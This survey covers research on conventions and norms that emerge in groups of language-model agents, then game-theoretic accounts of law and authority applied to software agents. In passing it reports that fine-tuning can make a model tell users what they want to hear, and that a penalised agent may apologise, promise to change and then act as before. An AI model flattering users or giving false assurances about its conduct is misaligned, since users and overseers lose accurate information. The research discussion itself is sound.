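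The bias comes from how agents respond to their early history. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, 48.7% on their second and 56.3% on their third. Among agents that had tried both letters and failed to match with either, those that tried Q and then M chose M next 55% of the time, while those that tried M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time. If agents treated the two letters alike, those two figures would add up to 100%. Because agents favor M, it turns up more often in successful interactions, which leads still more agents to choose it.

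Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model came to favor one of two random strings by its second move, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of such biases. They conclude that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individual agents.

### The effect of group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how this bias changes as a group grows. Because running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, they simulated agents using choice probabilities recorded from the model. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so they recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory. The simulations closely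 matched runs with the actual models.

The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words from a test for stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". Given "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

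The same word won more often in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and 72%, 98% and 100% at the successively larger sizes. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

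Chance matters less in a large group because random differences between agents tend to average out. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent independently picks M with probability 55% and the majority letter wins. The other letter would win about 31% of the time among 25 agents, but less than 0.1% among 1,001.

Flint and colleagues make this precise with an equation for very large groups. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. Then

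d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term on the right counts agents leaving state *k*, and the sum counts agents arriving in it. The equation has no random part, so a very large group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path. For some pairs of words, agreement on the weaker word is unstable, so a small departure from it grows. For others, agreement on either word would last, but the path from empty memories leads only to the stronger one. But large groups of Llama agents never settled on one word from "old" and "young", or from "less" and "more".

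### Networks and memory

In these experiments any agent could meet any other, but most real agents deal with a limited set of partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same recorded probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For three of the four models, groups agreed fastest when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four partners, agreement could take 12 times as long.

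The network rarely changed which word won. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word usually won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In groups of 10,000, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four partners.

A sparse network could also make agreement possible. Large groups of Llama agents always settled on either "old" or "young" when each agent had four fixed partners. They no longer did so when Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling the partners, so agreement depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly.

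In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 simulations with groups of 16 agents, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent had three partners and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. By the end, partners chose the same letter between 85% and nearly 100% of the time on average, but different parts of the network often still used different letters. Agents that linked these parts matched their partners less often than other agents did, because their partners followed different conventions.

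Longer memories left more letters in use, plausibly because agents kept responding to outdated experience. Their effect on how quickly groups settled depended on the network. In four networks with little clustering, groups settled after an average of 419 interactions with a memory of 2 and 615 with a memory of 10. In four networks that were more centralised or clustered, the average fell from 926 with the shorter memory to 190 with the longer one. With a long memory, the clustered groups settled quickly because each cluster fixed on its own letter.

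Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent assumes that its partners will choose each letter as often as they have in its memory. If partners chose F three times out of five and J twice, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 points for F and 10 for J. Under reinforcement learning, an agent favors the letter that has earned it the most on average. Fictitious play fitted the choices better at every memory length. This gives some support for treating these regularities as conventions, because conventions rest on expectations about others.

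### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group can lose a convention. They started groups in full agreement on Q or M and had some agents, called committed agents, always choose the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that converts the rest.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
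| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

M was harder to overturn than Q for every model except Claude. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even with no committed agents. Agreement on Q is an equilibrium, but these agents didn't reliably choose their best response. Each figure comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory, so small differences between models aren't reliable. Damon Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention in groups of people.

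*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve smaller open models on a similar game with 24 agents and ten names. In one run with Qwen3-32B, all 24 agents had agreed on a name when six of them began to push another. The whole group was using the new name 162 interactions later. Bin Tareaf chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a minority succeeds. Across the benchmark, agents running two of the models gave up their convention when 20% of the group was committed to another name. This took 30% with two other models and 40% with three. With another two, the agents kept their convention at every share tested, up to 40%.

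The position of the committed agents matters as well as their number. Passaro and colleagues simulated networks in which a few agents have many partners. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the least connected. A marketplace's agent that deals with most members of a trade would hold one of the best-connected positions. For most models, a minority also needed fewer members on a network than in a fully mixed group, where any two agents could meet, so tests on fully mixed groups can overstate how secure a convention is.

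### Did the models recognise the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may simply have reproduced material about such experiments from their training data. They showed the prompt to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge on one option.

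Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked took the prompt to describe a game with a single partner. Advice for two players could prevent agreement in a group, because different pairs would match on different letters and then stick to them. Recognising the game also would not explain why groups abandon a successful letter when a minority pushes another one.

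This reply is convincing about which letter wins and when a group changes its letter, because the published research doesn't determine either. But recognising the game could still explain why agents try to match and repeat their successes, and those habits produce much of the convergence.

In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, ten of the twelve models usually formed conventions, six of them at the earliest point the test could detect. Bin Tareaf had records of early play for five of these six. In all five, the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, which every agent had seen in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, these five models needed 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name as before, so they had a shared focal point but needed some interaction to settle on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided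 the problem of list order by shuffling the letters for every choice.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs to reward mismatches and reports that conventions still formed. If agents converge even when it loses them points, they can't simply be maximising the stated score, and Barrie and Törnberg's explanation becomes more plausible. Whether a convention formed could also depend on trivial details of the prompt. Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table.

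Every group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, which makes a shared focal point more likely. Agents from different developers might find it harder to agree at the start, but the difference may matter less once they have some history to respond to. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini the histories behind 240 of Gemini's decisions, and each chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time.

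### When does a shared habit count as a norm?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for norms, none of which assumes anything about what happens inside an agent. The paper uses "norm" broadly enough to include conventions such as a shared name.

1. Regularity: the members' behavior becomes more alike.
2. Social maintenance: the members keep the regularity in place by how they affect one another. They must be able to influence each other, each must act as though it has something to gain or lose (a stake), and others must be able to affect that stake. To test this, a researcher removes their means of affecting one another's stakes and checks whether the regularity disappears.
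3. Multiple equilibria: separate groups in similar conditions can settle on different regularities. To test this, a researcher runs the system many times.

If all the animals in a dry region drink at one waterhole, their behavior fails the test of social maintenance because the landscape explains it. Trading firms, by contrast, affect one another's profits when they race to react fastest, but the race fails the test of multiple equilibria because every such market heads towards the highest speed that technology allows.

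Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared letter in a group of 24 agents choosing from ten letters is a norm, because the agents come to use one letter, each agent's choice affects its partner's score (social maintenance), and different runs end on different letters (multiple equilibria). They infer social maintenance from the design of the game, since Flint Ashery and colleagues never tested the effect of removing the scores from an established group. Whether there are multiple equilibria depends on the options. When Llama 3 agents could choose only Q or M, all 40 groups settled on M, so on that evidence their shared letter would not meet the multiple-equilibria criterion.

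Group size can also change whether a shared word passes the third test. When GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", small groups can settle on either word, so the one they share passes, but large enough groups always settle on "African", so theirs fails. Anagnou and Salge call such a pattern social scaffolding, meaning that the agents maintain it among themselves but the structure of their interaction fixes the outcome. Each agent chooses by the same probabilities whatever the group's size, and the results differ only because chance can still tip a small group towards "White".

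Lewis's definition can give a different answer, because it requires that another regularity would have served, but not that the group might have reached it. In some of the large groups that Flint and colleagues studied, the other word would also have lasted if everyone had already been using it, so the winning word could still be a convention in Lewis's sense. It is also unclear which conditions count as similar in Anagnou and Salge's test. Large groups of GPT-4o agents can settle on "she" or "he" depending on which agents can meet each other, so the test's result depends on whether groups with different networks count as similar.

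The threshold matters in practice whichever definition one prefers, because a firm that tests 24 agents may see them settle on one convention and then find that thousands of the same agents settle on another.

### Stakes from the prompt and from training

The experimenters told the agents how many points a match was worth, so the agents may only have solved a game described to them. Anagnou and Salge largely accept this objection. Formal models already predict that such payoffs produce conventions, so the experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when given a stake in it, but not which norms they would form without one. Many experiments on people also specify payoffs, but researchers know much more about what people care about outside the laboratory. The payoffs don't explain everything, though, because they gave the agents no reason to prefer M to Q.

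A stake in the prompt, such as points to maximise, lasts only while that text is in the model's context. Training can also leave a model acting as though something matters to it across many different prompts. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated stake, without suggesting that the model has needs of its own. Some emulated stakes may come from the human writing that models first learn to predict. Others may come from fine-tuning that rewards responses people like, which can lead a model to tell users what they want to hear.

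Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent to "get a good deal" but gives it no score to maximize. The agent may also try to help the supplier's agent. How it balances these aims depends partly on its training, so nobody could use a table of payoffs alone to predict the conventions among many such agents.

The evidence for emulated stakes is still thin. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between texts by people and texts by language models, including product descriptions and film summaries. The models favored the machine-written texts more often than human raters did, although the prompt offered no reward. Anagnou and Salge take this as a sign of an emulated stake. But by their own definition, an agent has a stake in something only if it changes its behavior when that thing is under threat, which this experiment didn't test. Models also tend to follow a majority without being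 told to. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), GPT-4o agents often abandoned a task that required crossing a lethal zone, though the prompt told them only that they would die if their energy ran out. Anagnou and Salge consider this result weaker evidence.

Anagnou and Salge accept that fine-tuning is a form of social maintenance, since people reward a model for behaving in a certain way, but they point out that this maintenance took place during training. A habit that deployed agents bring with them counts as a norm of their group only if the agents can also affect what the others gain or lose by keeping it.

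Anagnou and Salge propose comparing prompts that state a payoff with prompts that leave the model to judge what matters, to find out which stakes models already have. For example, a researcher could promise some groups of agents points for using the same date format and tell other groups only that they handle deliveries. Running the same experiment on a model before and after fine-tuning would help show which stage of training produced a stake. Researchers could then apply the three tests to groups of models that can reward or penalise one another.

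Researchers could also use records from deployed systems to reconstruct a past situation, remove the channels through which the agents affect one another's stakes, and replay it to see whether the regularity persists. Anagnou and Salge advise measuring what agents do rather than what they say, because a penalised agent may apologise and promise to change, then behave as before.

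## How can authority that rests on expected compliance be defined formally?

In the letter experiments, no agent had authority over the others, and a convention emerged from many separate meetings. Groups also solve coordination problems by following an authority, as when people act on a law passed by a parliament or a standard published by a registry. The announcement itself doesn't force anyone to comply, so a theory of authority has to explain why people do.

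### What a law leaves unchanged

Economists have usually treated a law as a change to the game that people play. Basu (2018), in *The Republic of Beliefs*, illustrates this approach with a firm deciding whether to open a coal mine. If the expected revenue is *R* and the cost is *C*, the firm opens the mine when *R* − *C* > 0. A new law then bans mining, and a firm that mines anyway pays a fine *F* with probability *p*. The firm now opens the mine only when *R* − *C* − *pF* > 0, so the ban stops the less profitable mines.

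Basu objects that this takes enforcement for granted. An inspector has to report the mine and a court has to impose the fine, but they could have done so before the law existed, and either could refuse now.

In *Laws and Authority* (2016), Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite formalize this objection. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and everything that anyone could physically do, so police officers, judges and jailers are players too. Its Nash equilibria depend on each player's available strategies, the outcome of each combination of strategies, what the players know, and how they value the outcomes. A law doesn't change what people can physically do or the physical results of their actions. For example, a prisoner ends up in a cell only if someone is willing and able to put him there. If the law also conveys no information, and people care only about physical outcomes, the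 set of equilibria stays the same.

A law can still change which equilibrium people expect. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses *E* for the set of equilibria and *S*(*e*) for how strongly equilibrium *e* stands out to the players. The focal equilibrium is the one with the highest *S*(*e*). Basu, like Mailath and colleagues, views a law as cheap talk, a message that does not itself change anyone's options or payoffs. On this view, a law leaves *E* unchanged and raises *S*(*e*) for one equilibrium.

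Suppose a law requires everyone to pay 12.27% of their income in tax, with terrible penalties for refusing. People pay because courts would otherwise sentence them and jailers would lock them up. Judges and jailers enforce these penalties because they would otherwise lose their jobs or go to jail themselves. If the law were removed but everyone else behaved as before, each person would still do best by carrying on, so the same behavior is an equilibrium without the law.

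Mailath and colleagues give real cases in which behavior did not match the written law. Long after the United States took California from Mexico, people there still applied Mexican law, which no longer had any force. During the Second World War, the American government imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property without due process. The constitution forbade this, but the courts acted as though it contained an exception. Connecticut had a law against the sale and use of contraceptives, but shops sold them openly.

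These cases make it plausible that a law works only through what people expect of one another. They do less to explain how people could arrive at a figure such as 12.27% if no one had announced it. The invariance argument implies only that once people had started paying it, they would have no reason to stop.

### Adding the enforcer to the game

Basu applies the argument to a prisoner's dilemma by adding the enforcer as a third player, who either looks away or fines anyone who defects. Each cell gives the payoffs of the first citizen, the second citizen and the enforcer.

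| | Enforcer looks away | Enforcer fines |
|---|---|---|
| **Both citizens cooperate** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **Only the first cooperates** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| **Only the second cooperates** | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| **Both citizens defect** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the enforcer does not fine defectors, each citizen gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. An enforcer facing two defectors earns 2 by not fining them and 1 by fining them, so defection without enforcement is an equilibrium. If the enforcer fines defectors, each citizen loses 1 by defecting. An enforcer facing two cooperators earns 1 from the policy of fining defectors and 0 from not having it, so cooperation with enforcement is also an equilibrium. Both equilibria exist without a law. A law against defecting can move people from the first to the second, but a law that calls for an outcome that is not an equilibrium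 will not be followed.

The legal scholar Odorović (2020), reviewing Basu's book, asks what would make a police officer enforce the law in such a game. The payoffs support this worry, because the enforcer prefers fining only when no citizen defects. If the enforcer could see what the citizens did before choosing, it would ignore every breach, since it would then get 2 instead of 1. A citizen could therefore defect and get 8 instead of 7, and the cooperative equilibrium would disappear.

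Someone must therefore penalise an enforcer who ignores violations. Basu adds a magistrate in a later version of the game. Odorović replies that nobody would penalise an officer for ignoring a rule that no law contains, and concludes that the law must change payoffs after all. But the officer's superiors could impose the same penalty without the law. Odorović's reply casts doubt on whether anyone would expect them to, and Basu thinks the purpose of laws is to create such expectations.

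The chain of penalties can also work without a final enforcer. ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish* describes how a person who rejects caste may still follow its rules for fear that others will ostracise them. Those others may ostracise rule-breakers because they fear being ostracised themselves if they don't.

### Authority as the effect of a message

The same reasoning applies to people who give orders. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu (2021) imagines a battalion that must suddenly climb one of ten hills. It will win only if every soldier picks the same hill, and there is no time to discuss which. If the army has named a commander in advance, the soldiers climb the hill the commander shouts out because they expect the others to. Basu calls the commander a focal person.

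Mailath and colleagues formally define de facto authority. In their model, each person *i* observes a private signal *s*ᵢ, and then everyone sends a public message, giving a list of messages *m*. Each person then takes the action αᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *m*), where αᵢ is their strategy. An outcome is a list of everyone's actions.

Person *k* has authority over a set of outcomes *A*\* if, for every outcome *a* in the set, *k* has some message *m*ₖ\* such that

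αᵢ(*s*ᵢ, (*m*ₖ\*, *m*₋ₖ)) = *a*ᵢ

for every person *i*, every signal and every combination *m*₋ₖ of the other people's messages. In words, *k* can bring about any outcome in the set by saying the right thing, whatever the others have said or privately know. Authority is absolute if the set contains every possible outcome.

In the running example, three friends, Ruth, Sam and Tess, choose between a Bulgarian, a Catalan and a Dutch restaurant. Each friend's signal is their ranking of the restaurants that evening, and each message proposes a restaurant. Each friend can go to any of the three restaurants, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 outcomes. BBB denotes the outcome in which all three friends go to the Bulgarian restaurant.

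Suppose everyone goes wherever Ruth proposes. She then has authority over the outcomes BBB, CCC and DDD. Her authority isn't absolute, because nothing she can say will send Sam to the Bulgarian restaurant and Tess to the Catalan one. To have absolute authority, she would need at least 27 different messages and friends who obeyed all of them.

Authority can also be partial. Suppose the Bulgarian and Catalan restaurants are downtown and the Dutch one is nearby. Ruth decides whether the group goes downtown, and Sam, who knows the area, decides which downtown restaurant they would go to. Ruth can ensure DDD. She can also ensure that the result is either BBB or CCC, but she can't choose between them. Mailath and colleagues describe this as authority over a collection of sets, meaning that for each set in the collection, Ruth has a message that guarantees an outcome in that set. Sam also has some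 authority, because he can rule out the Catalan restaurant by naming the Bulgarian one.

A group has authority over a set of outcomes if its members can bring about any outcome in the set by choosing their messages together. Ruth and Sam jointly have authority over BBB, CCC and DDD, although neither has it alone. Under majority rule, the friends go wherever at least two of them propose, and if all three proposals differ, each goes to their own choice. No single friend has authority under this rule, since the other two could outvote them, but any two together do.

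A legislature is a fixed group that decides by majority rule. Suppose a university department has an annual dinner, and everyone goes where most of its five-member executive committee proposes. Any three committee members can then decide where the dinner is held, whatever the other two or the rest of the department say. More generally, a group is a majority-rule legislature with authority over a collection of sets of outcomes if, for each set, any subgroup containing more than half the group's members can guarantee that the outcome is in that set.

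Mailath and colleagues call a legislature proper if no smaller part of it would also count as a legislature with the same authority. This condition seems meant to exclude members whose votes never matter, but it is too strict. In an ordinary committee of three, any two members who agree can decide everything, so those two form a legislature by the definition and the full committee is not proper.

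Authority may also depend on circumstances. Suppose the friends follow Ruth, except that Tess goes to the Bulgarian restaurant whenever it is her favorite, as it is in two of her six possible rankings. Ruth can always bring about BBB, but she has authority over all three common choices only under the other four rankings.

### Why the definition leaves out payoffs

Mailath and colleagues left payoffs, which represent what each person wants, out of these definitions so that they could define authority before asking who has it and why. Their definition of authority therefore covers obedience from very different motives. In another of their examples, a frail Mafia boss orders a subordinate to murder an informer. The subordinate would rather not, but he expects other members to kill him if he refuses. The boss has authority over him in the same sense that Ruth has authority over her friends.

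Power is usually defined more broadly than authority. *Power relations in Game Theory* (2023) cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who says one person has power over another by getting them to do what they otherwise would not, and the economist Pranab Bardhan, who says power includes the ability to alter the game so that the other person's equilibrium outcome changes. Someone who locks a door has power in both senses. Authority as Mailath and colleagues define it works only through what people say, so locking the door doesn't count, but an order that makes others lock it does.

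Because the definition leaves out payoffs, it also allows strategies that no sensible person would follow. For example, the friends might go to three different restaurants whenever Ruth told them to, though each wanted company. To find out which kinds of authority could last, Mailath and colleagues add payoffs and look for equilibria. In an equilibrium, each person's action must be the best available given their beliefs and what the others will do, and each message must be the best one to send given how people will respond. People must also draw correct conclusions about one another's signals from the messages they receive.

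### Who could hold authority

Suppose each friend gets 0 unless all three meet. If they do meet, a friend gets 3 at their favorite restaurant, 2 at their second choice and 1 at their least favorite. If the others are going where Ruth says, Sam gets at least 1 by going too and 0 by going elsewhere, so he follows her. Ruth does best by naming her own favorite. Everyone following Ruth is therefore an equilibrium, but the same reasoning applies if everyone follows Sam or Tess instead.

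Ruth benefits from having authority. She always gets 3, while Sam gets 2 on average if their rankings are unrelated. Sam would prefer that everybody follow him, but he can't gain by ignoring Ruth on his own.

In general, if every outcome in *A*\* is a Nash equilibrium whatever the players' private signals turn out to be, authority over *A*\* is indeterminate, meaning that any person or group holds it in some equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, everyone plays their part in the outcome the group's members unanimously name, or in a fixed outcome from *A*\* if the members disagree. Each player expects the others to play their parts in a Nash equilibrium, so does best by playing their own. The members also have no reason to change their messages. A group of one names the outcome it expects to like best. In a larger group, if all the members name the fixed outcome, a member who named another would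 only create a disagreement, which leads to the same fixed outcome.

So payoffs alone can't explain why people obey one person and not another. Among the friends, who has authority is a convention in Lewis's sense, since they could just as well have followed Sam. Mailath and colleagues use separate models to explain how authority shifts over time and how courts protect their own.

Better information can favor one player as the authority. If all the players want the same thing and only one of them knows the state of the world, there is an equilibrium in which that player has authority over the outcomes that are best in at least one state, and on average no other equilibrium is better for anyone. For example, suppose three delivery agents each earn 2 if they all go to the open port, 1 if they all go to the closed one and 0 if they split up. They each earn 2 by following an agent that knows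 which port is open, compared with 1.5 on average by following one that guesses correctly half the time.

Following the guesser is still an equilibrium, since an agent that left the others would get 0. Information rules out the guesser's authority only if acting alone can be better than obeying. Suppose going to the closed port together earns nothing, while an agent alone at the open port earns 1. The informed agent will then ignore any instruction to go to the closed port, so the guesser can't have authority over both.

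Dewan and Myatt (2008) reach a related conclusion in a model of leadership where followers want to do the right thing and to act together. A leader's influence grows with good judgement and with clarity, the ability to convey ideas. An unclear message can fail, as the delivery date in the coffee order did.

Stubbornness can also limit who has authority. If Ruth will eat only at the restaurant she has proposed, and her friends care most about being together, they have to follow her. Nobody else can have authority over where the group meets, because Ruth wouldn't go along. Mailath and colleagues overstate the case when they say that such a person can have authority over every outcome, since someone who cares only about where she herself eats would go to her favorite restaurant even after naming another. The committed agents that overturned conventions in the letter experiments had similar power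 over their groups, even though no one had appointed them and they knew nothing that the others didn't.

### A registry agent that names a protocol

The definition is easy to apply to software. Suppose a registry agent posts the name of a message protocol, and every other agent in the trade then picks a protocol to use. The registry has authority over the choice of a common protocol if, for every protocol *p* on offer, it can post something that leads every agent to use *p*. This must hold whatever private instructions the agents have and whatever other agents post.

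To establish that the registry has this kind of authority, a tester would need to have it name a protocol other than the one the agents already use and see whether they switch. A log in which every agent used the protocol the registry named would not be enough, because that protocol might have been their default anyway. The tester should also have a rival agent post a conflicting recommendation, and give some agents instructions from their owners to keep the old protocol.

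Requiring every agent to always comply is too strict for language models. If each of 100 agents follows the registry with an independent probability of 99%, all 100 follow it only about 37% of the time. Measuring the share of agents that follow each announcement would be more useful.

If every agent can run every protocol and gains only when all of them use the same one, then settling on any one protocol is an equilibrium, whatever the agents privately know. Authority over the choice is then indeterminate and could belong to the registry, a large importer's agent or a hobbyist's bot that publishes a list of suppliers. But if one important agent can run only an old protocol, the others may have to use it too. A registry that can also disconnect agents changes what they are able to do, so its power no longer rests on cheap talk alone.

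### Do laws only coordinate?

In the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that laws can work by giving people information as well as by coordinating them. A one-way street sign coordinates drivers and could conceivably work without sanctions or legitimacy. A ban on smoking near a fuel depot may teach people that the air there is explosive, and this new knowledge can change the set of equilibria.

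Mailath and colleagues exclude this case from their invariance argument but allow for it in their model, where messages can reveal private signals. The objection therefore limits the argument but does not refute it. It also means that people may follow an expert both because of what the expert knows and because others follow, and observers may not be able to tell from their behavior how much each reason matters.

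People may also feel bound by a law. If passing a law against theft makes a thief feel guilty, it changes how the thief values the stolen goods, and the invariance argument no longer applies. Mailath and colleagues accept that this happens and count such conditioning among the foundations of civilised societies, but they set it aside to study the case in which people care only about physical outcomes. Late in his book, Basu also accepts that laws can change people's preferences by giving them "pangs of conscience". Odorović considers this a sharp break with Basu's earlier claim that a law can't change the game. The two positions are consistent only if the earlier claim assumes fixed preferences. How much compliance comes from coordination is then an empirical question.

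The effects of sanctions, legitimacy and coordination are hard to separate outside the laboratory. McAdams and Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, isolated coordination in a laboratory game like the one between the two drivers at the loading bay, in which each player wants the other to yield. A third party's message that drew attention to one equilibrium tended to produce it, even when a visibly random mechanical process chose the message. Such a message carries no information about the game and has no claim to legitimacy, so the result is good evidence that coordination can work without sanctions or legitimacy. Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, manipulated people's beliefs about the legal environment in an experiment on corruption. They conclude that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough by itself to produce the intended equilibrium,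 which fits Basu's emphasis on beliefs.

Software agents could have something like a sense of obligation if training has taught them to comply with anything presented as official policy. Researchers could test for this by credibly telling an agent that the others are ignoring the registry. An agent that was only trying to match the others would stop following it, while one trained to obey official policy might continue.

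## How is such authority gained, kept and lost?

If three friends could as easily follow Ruth, Sam or Tess, something other than payoffs must decide whom they follow. It could be their experience of who has given good advice, or a custom about whose advice to follow. Mailath and colleagues model the first possibility.

### Authority that follows success

Their model fits the three delivery agents, who do best if they all go to the better of two ports and earn nothing if they split up. Either port may be better on a given day, and each agent *i* makes its own forecast of which it will be. That forecast is right with probability *q*ᵢ, which is above one half, and the agents' errors are independent. All three announce their forecasts before they leave.

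At any time, the group follows either majority rule or one particular agent:

- Under majority rule, everyone goes to the port that at least two agents recommend. If it turns out to be the worse port and the third agent had recommended the other, that agent has authority from the next day.
- Under one agent's authority, everyone goes where that agent recommends. If it turns out to be the worse port and both the others had recommended the better one, majority rule returns.
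- In every other case, nothing changes.

Agent 1 therefore takes over from majority rule with probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃), when it alone is right. It loses authority with probability (1 − *q*₁)*q*₂*q*₃, when it alone is wrong. In the long run, the group moves in each direction equally often. Let *r*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ/(1 − *q*ᵢ) be the odds that agent *i* is right, and let *D* = *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₁² + *r*₂² + *r*₃². The long-run shares of days are then

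majority rule: *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃/*D*, and agent *i*: *r*ᵢ²/*D*.

| | Accuracies 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | Accuracies 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Days under majority rule | 19.1% | 43.75% |
| Days under agent 1 | 76.6% | 18.75% |
| Days under agent 2 | 2.1% | 18.75% |
| Days under agent 3 | 2.1% | 18.75% |
| How often the majority is right | 79.2% | 78.4% |
| How often agent 1 is right | 90% | 70% |
| How often the group picks the better port | 86.7% | 73.7% |

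When one agent is much better informed, it usually has authority. In the first case, agent 1 keeps authority for an average of 28 days each time it takes over, while the other two keep it for less than 5. The group benefits from this because agent 1 is right more often than the majority.

With three equally accurate agents, the group would do best to keep majority rule, yet majority rule holds on only about 44% of days. It ends whenever two agents are wrong and the third is right, which has an 18.9% chance of happening each day. One agent's authority ends only when that agent is wrong and both others are right, which has a 14.7% chance. A single agent makes more mistakes than the majority, but about half the time when it is wrong, at least one of the others makes the same mistake, so it keeps its authority.

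Mailath and colleagues assume this switching rule rather than deriving it from what the agents want. The group reacts only to the latest day's result. Agents that kept a tally of past results would eventually discover that none of three equals deserved to replace the majority.

Authority can also change in ways that a group's official rules forbid. Mailath and colleagues cite the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who argues that Americans have changed their constitution three times without following the formal procedures: when they adopted it, after the Civil War and during the New Deal. On this account, even opponents accepted the changes once they saw that most people and institutions had.

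### The crown and the arbitrator

Someone with no record of success can gain authority too. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, the economist Roger Myerson imagines strangers with name tags sitting in a circle. Each writes down one player's name. If they all write the same name, each gets $100 and the player they named gets $200. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves.

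The players may well all name the one with the crown, because each expects the others to. In a culture where leaders carry a staff, they might ignore the crown and name a player with a staff. But if each player instead got $100 whenever somebody wrote that player's name, they would all write their own names, and the crown would make no difference.

Myerson uses the same idea to explain how an arbitrator with no power can settle disputes. Suppose two agents want the same loading slot, which is worth 20. Each can claim it or leave. An agent that claims alone gets 20, an agent that leaves gets 0, and if both claim, each loses 1. In two equilibria, one agent claims and the other leaves. If nothing distinguishes the agents, they may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each claims with probability 20/21. Both then claim about 91% of the time, and each earns 0 on average.

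Now a third agent recommends which of them should claim the slot. The agent told to leave expects the other to claim it, so it would lose 1 by claiming it too. This makes the recommendation self-fulfilling, and Myerson calls whoever makes it a focal arbitrator. If the arbitrator decides by tossing a coin, each agent gets 10 on average. This works only if the loser can't ask another arbitrator for a second toss, so the agents also need a shared understanding of whose decision is final. Myerson suggests that an oracle's decision can be final where people believe that a spirit will not answer the same question twice.

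People with many such disputes could follow one leader's instructions in all of them. Myerson's imaginary islanders might choose the eldest, the tallest or the winner of a chess tournament, or they might hold an election. Any method works if everyone understands it. The islanders could also have separate leaders for the north and the south, or remove a leader who exceeded agreed limits. They would then ignore the former leader's instructions, even though that person had not changed. The model does not ensure that the arrangement is fair, and giving way to a bully could be just as stable.

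The crown and the island both depend on a shared culture, which the model takes as given. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) similarly criticize most research on law for assuming that a legal order is already in place. They admit that they don't yet know how to build one where none exists.

### A speed limit that needs company

Once a group recognises an authority, its members keep obeying only if they expect enough others to obey. Mailath and colleagues illustrate this with a speed limit. Let *x* be the share of drivers who keep to it. Safer roads are worth (*A* + 1)*x* to everyone, where *A* + 1 measures the value of safety. A driver who speeds also gains 1 in convenience but expects a penalty of 2*x*, because speeders are easier to catch when few others speed. Speeding therefore adds 1 − 2*x* to a driver's payoff. Each driver does best by keeping to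 the limit if more than half of drivers do, and by speeding if fewer than half do. Everyone complying and everyone speeding are both equilibria.

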